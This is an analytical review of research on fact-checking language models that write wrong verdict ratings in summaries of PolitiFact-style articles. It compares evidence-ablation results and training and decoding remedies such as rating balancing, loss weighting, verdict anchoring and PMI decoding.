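If a model's verdict depends on the article, removing the deciding sentences should change the verdict. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, gave models a claim and a set of numbered sentences. The models had to label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and list the sentences that justified the label. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times.

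They used only claims that the full text supports or refutes. A model that relied entirely on the text would start with the right label and then switch to "not enough information", so its accuracy would drop to zero. The table shows the percentage of claims labelled correctly on FEVER, a collection of claims checked against Wikipedia. The last two columns are calculated from the relative falls that Deng and colleagues report.

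| Model | All sentences | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87 | 39 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83 | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 47 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 96 | 86 | 86 |

Fine-tuning made Llama more accurate and much less dependent on the evidence. The fine-tuned model still gave the right label for 86% of the claims after every sentence it had cited was removed. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken the link between a verdict and its source in a newer model.

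Deng and colleagues attribute the persistent answers to facts that models memorised in their original training. As support, they found that removing evidence generally moved the original Llama model's internal state towards its state with no evidence. But memory doesn't fully explain why fine-tuning made such a difference. The fine-tuning data contained only supported and refuted claims, so the model may have learned that "not enough information" is never the correct answer. That would be an effect of frequency, though more extreme than in PolitiFact's data, where every rating is fairly common.

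Frequency can't explain why most of the remaining labels were right. To get them right, the model needed memorised facts, clues in the wording of the claims, or evidence that had survived the deletions. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that some evidence may have survived, but this probably isn't the main cause of fine-tuning's effect on FEVER. The fine-tuned model found 85% of the evidence that human annotators had marked, compared with 69% for the original, so the deletions should have hurt it more.

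Deleting evidence almost never reversed a verdict, with switches between "supported" and "refuted" below 3% for every model counted. The count excluded the conventionally fine-tuned Llama. Missing evidence therefore didn't push these models towards calling true claims false. However, they could abstain or rely on memory, and a summariser writing about a mayor's tree-planting figures for PolitiFact probably couldn't.

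A closer test would be to reverse the evidence, but Deng and colleagues did not do this. In the invented example of the mayor who claimed 12,000 trees, researchers could change the planting records from 12,040 to 4,000 and rewrite the rest of the article to match. The verdict should then change from True to False. If a model writes "False" for both versions, the article is not determining its verdict.

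Deng and colleagues largely removed the problem by adding training examples that lacked the deciding sentences and had "not enough information" as the correct answer. Accuracy measured against the original labels then fell from 96% to 1% after one deletion, as it should. With the evidence present, the extra training barely reduced accuracy on FEVER, but accuracy on a set of climate claims was 75%, compared with 84% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method also teaches a model to abstain, so a summariser that always has to give a rating would need a different training target.

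Newer models seem to abstain more readily. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with passages written for other claims on related topics. Two Qwen 3.5 models, tested both alone and with several copies checking each other, gave a definite verdict on only 7% to 14% of the claims. These figures include both right and wrong verdicts, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracies in the table.

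Larger models may also do better. After four deletions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 still gave the right verdict on 4% of the claims, compared with 14% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In the overshadowing experiments, however, larger models were somewhat more likely to replace a rare answer with a common one. These results are compatible because a model can be better at noticing missing evidence and still learn a frequent answer more thoroughly.

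### Do current models lean towards False?

A hallucinated verdict is easier to explain if the model already favours "false" before fine-tuning. To test for this bias, researchers need similar numbers of true and false claims, or separate results for each. In their main experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues gave four models 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones and 90 with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Each claim came with the evidence annotators had recorded, mixed with irrelevant passages. The models answered without reasoning first. Here, a definite verdict means any answer except "not enough information".

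| Model | Supported claims right (of 105) | Refuted claims right (of 105) | Wrong definite verdicts (of 300 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 28 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 38 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 19 | 38 | 22 |

The smallest model recognised supported and refuted claims at almost the same rate, while the larger ones recognised far fewer of the supported claims. Most of this gap reflects caution rather than a lean towards "false". Qwen 3.5 27B missed 61 supported claims but gave only 28 wrong definite verdicts in the whole test, so at least 33 of those misses must have been abstentions, apart from a few replies that the program couldn't process. It was less accurate overall than the smaller Qwen model, but less likely to give a wrong definite verdict.

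GPT-5.4 shows the same caution. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) tested it on scientific claims, supplying the abstracts of the relevant papers. It recognised 62% of the supported claims and labelled another 33% as lacking enough information. It must have labelled the remaining 5% or so as contradicted, which is the nearest thing to a published rate of a recent model calling true claims false when given the right source. The older GPT-4 recognised 81% of the supported claims and 86% of the contradicted ones.

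It is unclear how these models would behave if they had to choose a rating. GPT-5.4 might divide the claims it was unsure about evenly, or call most of them false. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) gives a hint. In that study, GPT-5.4 mini scored 2,159 PolitiFact claims for how misleading they were, which left it no way to abstain. With the researchers' chosen cut-off, the model correctly classified 92% of the claims rated False or Mostly False, but only 52% of those rated True or Mostly True. A different cut-off raised the second figure to 66%, so the size of the gap depends partly on the cut-off. The model was also scoring claims rather than summarising articles about them.

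Other models lean the opposite way. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), Llama 3.1 recognised only 39% of the scientific claims that the evidence contradicted, and Mistral 27%. Qwen3 recognised 80% of them, but only 63% of the supported claims. The direction of the bias evidently varies between models. Usmanova and colleagues also found that the ranking of fact-checking systems depends strongly on the subject area and the measure used, so developers of a summariser would have to measure its bias on their own material.

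*A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims* (Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to that material. They gave eight models social media posts along with related fact-checks, including machine-written summaries and the fact-checkers' ratings, and asked whether each post was true, false or unverifiable. The best model, Mistral Large with 123 billion parameters, had a macro F1 score of 63 out of 100. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. Without the fact-checks, the same model scored 27, less than the 31 it would have got by calling every post false.

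A score of 63 is surprisingly low for a model that can read the fact-checkers' ratings, although some of the fact-checks it received may have been about a different claim. The test had 880 false posts and only 55 true ones, and the score doesn't show how many of the true posts the model called false. Counting those mistakes would take little work and would give the first error rate of this kind for large models that read summaries of fact-checks. With so few true posts, each mistake would change that rate by almost two percentage points.

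## Can changes to the training or the input prevent it?

No published study appears to have applied a remedy to hallucinated verdicts and counted how many were left. But several remedies follow from the proposed mechanism, and researchers have tried most of them on related problems. The mechanism requires three conditions: the model has learned to end with a rating, it has to choose that rating itself, and the article gives it too little information to outweigh a common ending. Removing any one of these conditions should reduce the errors.

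### Deleting the verdict sentence or leaving a gap in it

The simplest remedy is to delete verdict sentences from the training texts, as Alhindi and colleagues did in LIAR-PLUS. A model fine-tuned without sentences like "We rate this claim False" should be unlikely to write them. Russo and colleagues didn't try this on LIAR++, but their model trained on Full Fact's verdict texts, which lack such sentences, gave no rating when it summarised a PolitiFact article.

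Deleting only the stock verdict sentence isn't enough. In PolitiFact's text on Donald Trump's finances, removing "We rate it False" would leave "Trump's statement is inaccurate", and a model could learn to write that about true claims. The word filter used for LIAR-PLUS missed such judgements. The oil spill text that Atanasova and colleagues reproduce from the dataset still calls the claim "not factually correct". Shukla and colleagues had annotators remove such sentences from articles by hand, then dropped 18 records because the remaining text was no longer enough to settle the claim. Deleting as thoroughly from verdict texts would probably remove some of the explanation too.

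The main drawback of deletion is that readers no longer get a rating and may not be able to infer one. Atanasova and colleagues showed annotators PolitiFact's own verdict texts without the sentences that reveal the rating. For each text, two annotators judged whether the claim was true or false, or answered that the text gave too little information. Both chose the correct answer for only 40% of the texts, and they disagreed on 47%. When they had to choose among all six ratings, both were right for 21%. Deletion would therefore avoid the occasional wrong rating but often leave readers unsure what the rating was, unless the publisher displayed it beside the text.

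Researchers could prevent hallucinated verdicts by changing every verdict sentence in the training data to "We rate this claim RATING". A program could then replace the placeholder RATING in each summary with the rating from the fact-checker's record. The model would learn the same ending for every article, so the frequency of False ratings in the data wouldn't matter. Researchers would also have to replace the definitions that PolitiFact's writers quote before a rating, because these reveal the rating.

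Nobody appears to have tested placeholders on fact-checks. They should make the stated verdict correct whenever the recorded rating is correct, but the model would still write its explanation without knowing the rating. For example, it could describe the mayor's tree-planting figure as misleading, and the program would then add "We rate this claim True".

### Balancing the ratings and the wording

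Balancing the ratings in the training data keeps the verdict sentence but makes the model less likely to default to False. In the earlier example, False still had a probability of 60% after weak evidence that the claim was true. Equal numbers of each rating would reduce that to 33%. The best support comes from Zhang and colleagues' experiments on invented facts, where smaller imbalances caused fewer errors, but those models had no article to read.

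Balancing the ratings by removing claims loses data. Cutting every rating in LIAR to the 1,050 claims of the rarest, Pants on Fire, would leave 6,300 of about 12,800 claims. Another option is to keep all the claims and give some of them more weight. *OpenFC* (2026) describes a system that searches for evidence and labels claims. Its training multiplied the updates for claims with conflicting evidence by 1.2 and for those with too little evidence by 1.5, which made learning more even across the labels. Supported and refuted claims had equal weights, so this did not test whether weighting reduces a bias towards False, but the same method could give true claims more influence.

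Balancing the training data also makes the model accept more false claims. In the earlier example of 300 false claims and 100 true ones, a model trained on balanced data would follow its reading of each article instead of always guessing False. It would wrongly reject about 67 fewer true claims but wrongly accept 100 more false ones. That is still an improvement if wrongly rejecting a true claim does more than 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly accepting a false one. In the chatbot experiments of He and colleagues, the first error changed readers' trust two to four times as much as the second.

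Balanced ratings help less if one exact sentence is still much more common than any other. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 200 articles, half of which support the claim and half of which refute it. Of the 100 refuting articles, 75 end with "We rate this statement as false". The 100 supporting articles are split evenly among four endings, one of which is "We rate this statement as true". Each True ending appears only 25 times, so beam search and greedy decoding would still tend to produce the False one.

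The solution is to make the wording equally varied for both ratings. Researchers could paraphrase the False endings until no single one dominates, or they could rewrite every ending as "We rate this claim" followed by the rating, which is easier to automate and gives each rating exactly one ending. Paraphrasing would probably lower ROUGE scores, since a model could no longer match the journalists' texts by repeating one formula. Nobody appears to have tried either method on verdict sentences.

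### Making the rating count for more

In a verdict text of 150 tokens, ordinary training gives a one-word rating 1/150 of the weight. Researchers can change this by averaging the loss separately over the explanation and the rating, then adding the two averages:

$$L = w_e L_{\text{explanation}} + w_r L_{\text{rating}}$$

If both weights are 1, the rating counts as much as the whole explanation. Raising the probability of the correct rating from 0.3 to 0.9 then lowers the loss by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, compared with 0.007 in ordinary training. Training therefore pushes the model much harder to learn which evidence separates true claims from false ones. Researchers who select a version of the model by its loss are also less likely to pick one that rates claims badly.

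In *Balanced Thinking*, Perek, Wiesel and colleagues (2026) used a loss of this form to train three models to reason about questions with images and then answer them. In one dataset they cite, the reasoning is about 150 times as long as the answer, almost the same imbalance as in LIAR++. They kept the answer's weight at 1 and gradually lowered the reasoning's weight from 1 to 0.5. Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, by 0.15 to 2.4 percentage points.

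Some of that gain may have come from models finishing their answers more often rather than choosing better ones. In three of the six comparisons, the share of outputs without a properly marked answer fell by more than accuracy rose. A model trained on LIAR++ probably leaves out its rating less often than those models left out their answers, so it might gain less.

Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went further by training models on whole texts first and then only on the final answers. Their main score, weighted 70% for accuracy and 30% for correct formatting, improved by about 5% on average. For the two largest models, roughly four fifths of the improvement came from one set of maths problems. On multiple-choice science questions, which are closer to choosing among six ratings, the score rose for two models, fell for two and stayed the same for one. Skipping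 the first stage badly damaged the formatting. On arithmetic problems, one model formatted 59% of its outputs correctly, compared with nearly 100% after training on whole texts.

Extra weight does not stop the model from favouring the most frequent verdict. If three quarters of the training texts end in False and the model can't interpret the evidence, it still minimises its loss by giving False a probability of 75%. Weighting therefore helps only if the articles contain evidence that the model could learn to use.

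### Learning to rate and explain together

Atanasova and colleagues tried to improve explanations by training one model both to select sentences for the explanation and to predict the rating. A model that has to predict the rating should focus more on the sentences that settle the claim. Each task had some layers of its own, and the model learned how much information to share between the tasks. The loss gave the explanation a weight of 0.9 and the rating 0.1, which made the two terms roughly equal in size.

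The joint model predicted ratings slightly better than a model that only predicted ratings, with an F1 score of 0.323 compared with 0.313. Its explanations scored slightly worse on ROUGE-1, at 0.351 compared with 0.357, but people did somewhat better at inferring ratings from them. The table shows how often two annotators reached each result when they judged whether a claim was true or false from its explanation alone.

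| Result | Journalists' texts | Explanations only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40.3% | 23.7% | 30.0% |
| Both wrong | 6.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| Both found too little information | 6.5% | 25.0% | 18.8% |
| Disagreed | 46.8% | 40.0% | 42.5% |

Each model's percentages are based on 80 explanations, so joint training raised the number that both annotators judged correctly from 19 to 24 and lowered the number they both judged wrongly from nine to seven. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The test also provides little evidence about verdict sentences, because both models copied sentences from articles whose rulings the researchers had removed. It suggests that joint training may help a model include the deciding evidence in its explanation.

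Newer models seem to benefit more. In *REFLEX*, Kong, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (8 billion) to give either a rating alone or a rating and an explanation. On a PolitiFact dataset with the ratings reduced to three, adding the explanation raised Llama's F1 score from 37 to 43 out of 100 and Qwen's from 42 to 47.

These models received only the claim, so their ratings depended on memorised facts and the claim's wording. In three of four comparisons, training with explanations but no evidence gave better ratings than training with evidence but no explanations. This is a mixed result for a summariser, because a model that rates claims well from memory can still contradict the article it is summarising.

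### Rewarding explanations that match the rating

Instead of imitating journalists word by word, a model can learn from a score for its whole text. Yao, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-End Multimodal Fact-Checking and Explanation Generation*, did this with Mocheg, a dataset of 15,601 claims from PolitiFact and another fact-checking site, Snopes. They trained BART to write an explanation from the claim, the evidence and a label: supported, refuted or not enough information. A separate classifier then read the explanation and estimated the probability of each label. The reward was the probability of the correct label minus the probabilities of the other two. Since the three add up to 1,

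$$R = p(\text{correct}) - \bigl(1 - p(\text{correct})\bigr) = 2\,p(\text{correct}) - 1$$

Training makes explanations with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 95%, the reward is 0.9. If a wrong verdict sentence lowers that probability to 5%, the reward is −0.9. Because a single word can change whether a text is rewarded or penalised, this reward is a more direct remedy than changing the weight of a token.

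Yao and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without the reward, or count wrong verdicts, so the reward's effect is unknown. The classifier was imperfect, with an F1 score of 88% on explanations written by journalists. The model also had the correct label in its input during training, so it could have earned much of the reward by repeating the label without using the evidence.

Another risk is that the classifier relies only on the verdict sentence. The journalists' explanations in Mocheg come from the closing sections of fact-checks, where PolitiFact usually states its rating. A classifier trained on them could reward any text with the right ending, however poor the reasoning. *IVT-Guard* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated content, describes a way to avoid this. A judge reads the model's reasoning with the stated answer removed and infers what the answer should be. The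 reward is positive only if the judge's answer, the model's answer and the correct answer all match. The penalty is larger when the reasoning supports the correct answer but the stated answer is wrong, as in the example of the mayor's trees.

*Veri-R1* (2025) describes a reward that discourages lucky guesses when a model checks claims against evidence. The model gets full credit for a correct "support" or "refute" label only if it also identifies all the evidence that annotators marked. A summariser trained this way would get less reward for writing "False" regardless of the article, but someone would first have to go through thousands of fact-checks and mark the sentences that determine the verdict.

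Rewarding a model for correct ratings can still favour always giving the most common one. Suppose a correct rating scores 1 and a wrong one −1, and three quarters of the claims are false. A model that always writes "False" averages $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. A model that bases its ratings on the article and is right two times in three averages $\tfrac{2}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$. Researchers would have to balance the true and false claims or give the true ones more weight for the reward to work as intended.

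### Giving the model the rating

PolitiFact publishes a rating with each article, so a summariser doesn't need to work one out. Truong and Tian propose the term "verdict anchoring" for including the rating in the input so that the model writes towards a known conclusion. This helps even when the shortened article is missing the sentences that settle the claim. With fine-tuning, a model could learn to copy the rating, which is much easier than judging a claim. The rating should come before the article so that truncation doesn't remove it.

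Truong and Tian used anchoring in a system for CheckThat! 2026, a competition in which programs write full fact-checking articles from source documents. They tested it on 200 items with Llama 3.1 8B. One of the scores, entailment, measures how far the generated article supports the content of the fact-checkers' own article. The other scores concern the use of sources.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Verdict-anchored prompt |
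|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.298 | 0.311 |
| Citation precision | 0.051 | 0.210 |
| Citation recall | 0.138 | 0.304 |
| Evidence coverage | 0.765 | 0.894 |
| Mean | 0.313 | 0.430 |

Entailment accounts for only about 3% of the rise in the mean. Truong and Tian suggest that a model that already knows the conclusion can concentrate on citing its sources. But other differences between the two prompts they compared may also have contributed. The competition's baseline, GPT-5-mini, also received the rating, and it scored 0.298 for entailment on the final test, almost the same as their 0.295.

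The results show little about hallucinated verdicts, because Truong and Tian did not count how often an article gave the wrong rating. Their 200 items would have suited such a count, since 44% of the claims were true and 46.5% were false. They also did not fine-tune the model, so the anchor did not have to overcome a habit learned from thousands of PolitiFact endings. A model that has not been fine-tuned may not follow explicit information reliably either. In Zhang and colleagues' proverb experiment, two models were told which ending to use but gave it less than a third of the time.

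Kong and colleagues provide somewhat closer evidence. They compared the explanations ChatGPT wrote when it was given the correct rating with those it wrote without it. They also used ChatGPT to score how misleading each explanation was, partly by checking whether it agreed with the rating. On the PolitiFact claims, the average score was 1.85 with the rating and 2.27 without it, where lower is better. This is expected, since ChatGPT often got the rating wrong on its own. The difference shows that explanations agree better with the correct rating when ChatGPT is given it, but not how often they contradicted an article.

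Anchoring has almost no downside for finished fact-checks, but it becomes a problem when nobody has rated the claim, because another model then has to supply the rating. Eldifrawi and colleagues describe systems that pass a predicted rating to the explanation model. This keeps the explanation consistent with the rating, but both can be wrong. In Yao and colleagues' system, the label predictor was right for 44% of claims when it used evidence from a search, and 51% when it used evidence journalists had selected.

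The resulting damage barely lowers ROUGE scores. With the journalists' evidence, replacing the correct labels with predicted ones lowered the explanations' ROUGE-1 score only from 0.455 to 0.439, even though about half the predicted labels were wrong.

A wrong anchor can also make an error harder to notice. In the invented tree example, a careful reader could spot the contradiction between the records and the rating. If the model were given the verdict False in advance, it might instead write, "The mayor's figure does not match city records, which show 12,040 trees. We rate this claim False." That explanation gives the reader a reason to believe the wrong verdict.

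## Can the error be stopped during or after writing?

Developers who can't retrain a summariser can still change how it picks each word, let software supply the rating, or check the text afterwards. Researchers have tested most of these methods on news summaries or short questions, and none of the studies counted wrong verdict sentences.

### Discounting words that are likely anyway

If a model writes "False" mainly because the word often follows "We rate this claim", decoding can discount words that would be likely without the article. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) does this by giving each candidate word the score

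$$\text{PMI}(y) = \log p(y \mid y_{<t}, X) - \log p(y \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is the candidate for position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is the text written so far, and $X$ is the article. The first probability comes from the summariser and the second from a separate language model that does not receive the article.

In an earlier invented example, the training texts end in False three times as often as True, and the summariser gives False a 60% probability when the evidence for a true claim is weak. Suppose the second model receives only the words "We rate this claim", so its probabilities match the training frequencies.

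| Next word | With the article | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| True | 0.40 | 0.25 | 1.6 |

Ordinary greedy decoding outputs "False". PMI is the logarithm of the ratio in the last column, so it favours "True", the word the article made more likely.

Using PMI for every word makes summaries worse. Van der Poel and colleagues found that it lowered ROUGE-L by 3.13%. Because they had found more uncertainty where hallucinations begin, they designed a conditional version that applies the discount only when the model is uncertain:

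$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid y_{<t}, X) - \lambda\, u_t \log p(y \mid y_{<t})$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of the discount. The switch $u_t$ is 1 when the entropy of the summariser's next-word probabilities is at or above a threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. This version lowered ROUGE-L by only 0.977%.

In the example, the choice changes from "False" to "True" when the two scores are equal, which happens at

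$$\lambda = \frac{\ln(0.60/0.40)}{\ln(0.75/0.25)} = \frac{\ln 1.5}{\ln 3} \approx 0.37$$

Van der Poel and colleagues selected a weight of 0.131 for the summariser they trained only on BBC articles and 0.656 for BART. Neither weight would have any effect here, because it applies only when entropy exceeds a threshold, and the selected thresholds were about 3.56 and 3.60. The entropy of a 60/40 choice is only 0.67, and even six equally likely ratings have an entropy of about 1.8. A developer would need a much lower threshold for the rating word. The BART weight would then be large enough to change the verdict, but 0.131 would still be too small.

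The formula gives the second model everything the summariser has written so far, including the explanation, which can also lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose a summary has already reported that city records confirm the mayor's tree-planting figure. From that text, the second model might give "True" a probability of 0.90, while the summariser gives it 0.85. The ratio is then 0.94 for "True" and 1.5 for "False" (0.15 divided by 0.10), so full PMI wrongly selects "False" where ordinary decoding would have selected "True". Giving the second model only "We rate this claim" avoids this.

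PMI can also favour rare ratings. If the article raises the probability of "Pants on Fire" from 1% to 2%, its ratio is 2, which is higher than the 1.6 for "True" in the table. Decoding should therefore exclude ratings to which the summariser assigns a very low probability.

### What happens to the other claims

Correcting the verdict on one true claim is weak evidence of the effect on a whole collection. In the earlier example of 300 false claims and 100 true ones, the model reads articles correctly two times in three. It reads 167 articles as pointing to True but still gives False a probability of 60% for each, so with ordinary decoding it labels every claim in the collection false.

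PMI changes none of these 167 verdicts at weights below 0.37 and all of them at a weight of 0.4 or 1. At those higher weights, the number of true claims called false falls from 100 to about 33, but the model also calls 100 false claims true, so total errors rise from 100 to about 133. With real articles the change would be more gradual, because the strength of the evidence varies.

PMI does badly here because a rating's frequency is useful information when new claims resemble the training data. It does better when they don't resemble it. For example, if the same model summarised 200 true claims and 200 false ones, always writing "False" would cause 200 errors, and PMI would reduce them to about 133.

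In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) measured a similar trade-off in a model that answers questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" They tested contrastive decoding, which runs a model a second time on a degraded input (here, the same image with random noise added) and subtracts that prediction from the normal one. The correct answer was "Yes" for half the questions in each set.

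| Question set | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | "Yes" answers, before | "Yes" answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random objects | 87.1% | 88.6% | 39.2% | 46.4% |
| GQA, misleading objects | 80.9% | 78.0% | 54.0% | 63.3% |

The method made the model answer "Yes" more often on both sets. Accuracy improved on the first set, where the model had said "Yes" too rarely, and fell on the second, where it had said "Yes" too often. A wrong "Yes" is a hallucinated object. Judging from the figures, these rose from about 1% to 4% of all questions on the first set and from 12% to 18% on the second, so the model hallucinated more objects even where its accuracy improved.

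A follow-up, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the correction was larger for hallucinated answers. With the noisy-image method, the size of the correction separated hallucinated from correct "Yes" answers barely better than chance (0.523, where 0.5 is chance). Two related methods reached 0.639 and 0.691. In image captions, random numbers of similar size worked as well as the correction or better. Bendre and colleagues attribute most of the gain in captions to a rule used alongside the correction, which discards unlikely words and so makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. A summariser that already uses beam search would gain little from such a rule.

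These results show why a developer should count both kinds of error instead of relying on accuracy. They don't show that PMI would fail on verdicts, because a noisy image is an indirect way to measure a model's habits, whereas the frequency of each rating after "We rate this claim" is easy to measure.

### How well these methods work on text

Van der Poel and colleagues got small, mixed results with conditional PMI. On BBC articles, one automatic measure of faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the smaller summariser and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART. Another fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the smaller summariser and from 0.232 to 0.227 for BART. The researchers trust the first measure more because its detector was trained on the same kind of summary, but they did not ask people to judge the outputs.

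Conditional PMI also lowered the scores of hallucinated words in human-written summaries, especially the first word of each hallucinated passage. However, the weight and threshold were chosen partly to lower those scores on the same 500 summaries, so the effect would probably be smaller on new texts.

One of their examples shows a possible side effect. An article described a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist. With conditional PMI, the smaller summariser wrote that the driver had "crashed into a car which killed a couple". The article does contain "a couple", in the driver's account of having drunk "a couple of pints". Favouring words associated with the source doesn't ensure that the model uses them correctly.

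Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, refined the discount by taking the subject into account. Their second model receives three keywords from the article, so it estimates which words are likely for that subject. With $d$ for the keywords and a short introductory phrase, the score is

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X, d, y_{<t}) - \lambda\, u_t \log p(y \mid d, y_{<t})$$

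In one example, an article predicted a successful year for Scottish businesses. Conditional PMI produced a summary about a "warning", a word that often appears in economic news. The subject-based version discounted that word and summarised the prediction correctly.

Chae and colleagues call their gains "relatively modest". They used AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports a summary on a scale of 0 to 100. On 11,333 BBC articles, BART averaged 60.02 with beam search, 60.09 with conditional PMI and 60.78 with the subject-based version. When they examined 500 summaries, they still found errors in 232, and in 120 of those the keywords had not represented the subject properly.

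For fact-checks, this version could adjust for some subjects having more false claims than others. PolitiFact rates most viral posts False, for example, so keywords typical of such posts would make the method discount "False" more heavily. That would help with a true viral post, but it would also make the model more likely to accept the many false ones.

*Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested context-aware decoding as a baseline. This method also discounts what a model would predict without the article. Added to greedy decoding, it lowered AlignScore in five of six combinations of model and dataset, though it raised the score when Flan-T5 used sampling. The models were not fine-tuned on the datasets, so they had no stock endings to suppress, but the results give little reason to expect the method to improve faithfulness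 in general.

### Restoring the part of the input that the model overlooks

The 2025 paper on knowledge overshadowing describes CoDA, a more targeted form of contrastive decoding. Zhang and colleagues mask parts of the input in turn and compare the predictions with and without each part to find one that the model is overlooking, which might be "African" in "Who is a famous African researcher in machine learning?" They then subtract each answer's log probability without that part from its log probability with it, which strengthens the part's effect.

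The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. The questions in NQ-Swap are about passages in which researchers have replaced the real answer with a different name, so the model has to answer from the passage instead of from memory.

| Task | Llama 2, greedy | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, greedy | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a required new ending | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
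| NQ-Swap | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Invented facts about times | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random tokens | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

These gains of 11 to 28 points are much more promising than PMI's results on news summaries. NQ-Swap is the task most like following a fact-check, since the passage contains the required answer, but both models still got it wrong more than 70% of the time.

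On a fact-check, CoDA could mask one sentence at a time. Suppose "False" has a probability of 60% when the article includes the sentence about the mayor's planting records and 80% when that sentence is masked. The sentence raises the probability of "True" from 20% to 40%, so subtraction would favour "True". But finding it requires an extra run of the model for every sentence tested. CoDA also can't restore a sentence that the summariser never received, and it could just as easily amplify a misleading quotation.

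### Why backtracking can miss a stock phrase

Backtracking deletes words that leave a model with no likely way to continue, and tries others. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model summarising a text about a dog begins "I live in", although the text names no place. Every possible place has a low probability, so the program deletes "in", tries "with" instead, and gets "I live with my dog".

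The CoBa method rejects a word if its probability is below 0.2 for Flan-T5 or 0.3 for LLaMA. If no acceptable alternative exists, it deletes the previous word and tries again. A stricter version also rejects words whose meaning is too far from that of every word in the article. The table shows AlignScore on the Newsroom collection, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Backtracking | Stricter version |
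|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.865 |
| LLaMA | 0.701 | 0.715 | 0.729 |

Chae and colleagues found no such benefit from Pinocchio, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues consider quite similar to their own. On BBC articles, Pinocchio's AlignScore was 57.83, below the 60.02 for ordinary beam search.

A hallucinated verdict could easily pass the probability test. In the invented example, "False" has a probability of 0.60, twice the higher cut-off. The words "We rate this claim" are even more likely to pass, because the model has learned to write them after nearly every explanation. With six ratings, the most likely one always has a probability of at least about 0.17, so a cut-off of 0.2 would reject it only if all six had almost equal probabilities. The stricter version wouldn't help much either, because if an article quotes someone calling the claim "false", the word is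 close to the source even though the verdict is wrong.

There is good evidence that learned associations can produce confident errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained models on profiles of invented people and varied how often a surname determined details such as birthplace. The stronger the association, the worse several detectors became at recognising made-up answers, including detectors based on the model's confidence. In tests on real questions, models including GPT-5 were also more confident and consistent when the subject and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles.

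*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that about 20% of Mistral's hallucinations in one setting had a certainty above 0.5. *HACK* (2025) looked only at hallucinations on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly, and put the share at 9% to 43% across models and measures. Both studies tested recall of facts, not summarising, so the percentages don't apply to verdicts. But the studies show that a test that flags low-probability output can miss a substantial share of errors.

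Raising the cut-off for every word would cause other problems. Liu and colleagues found that faithful words had an average probability of only 0.5 to 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.7 would reject much of a good summary. A developer could instead apply it only to the rating and omit the verdict sentence when no rating passes. In the example of 400 claims, the model gives False a probability of 60% when its reading points to True and about 86% when it points to False. The three approaches would give these results:

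| Decoding | True claims called false | False claims called true | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable rating | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Full PMI | 33 | 100 | 0 |
| No rating below 70% | 33 | 0 | 167 |

Omitting uncertain ratings gives the fewest errors, but none of the 100 true claims gets a correct verdict. The 33 remaining errors are the ones in which the model is most confident.

### Letting software write or restrict the rating

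When a fact-checker has already rated the claim, software can insert that rating into the summary. It could monitor the output for sentence openings such as "We rate" or "We rule", stop the model there, and add a sentence with the recorded rating. Unlike verdict anchoring, this method doesn't rely on the model to copy the rating from its input. It also works with an existing summariser, whereas a placeholder requires new training texts.

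As with a placeholder, the inserted sentence would match the record but could contradict the explanation before it. The program therefore needs to check the explanation for judgements such as "inaccurate" and for quoted definitions of a rating. If it finds a conflict, it could request another summary or send the text to an editor.

The software has to control the word in the verdict sentence itself, not just require the recorded rating to appear somewhere in the summary. Van der Poel and colleagues mention earlier decoding methods that take key phrases from a source and force them into the summary. A model forced to include "true" could still write "Supporters say this is true. We rate it False."

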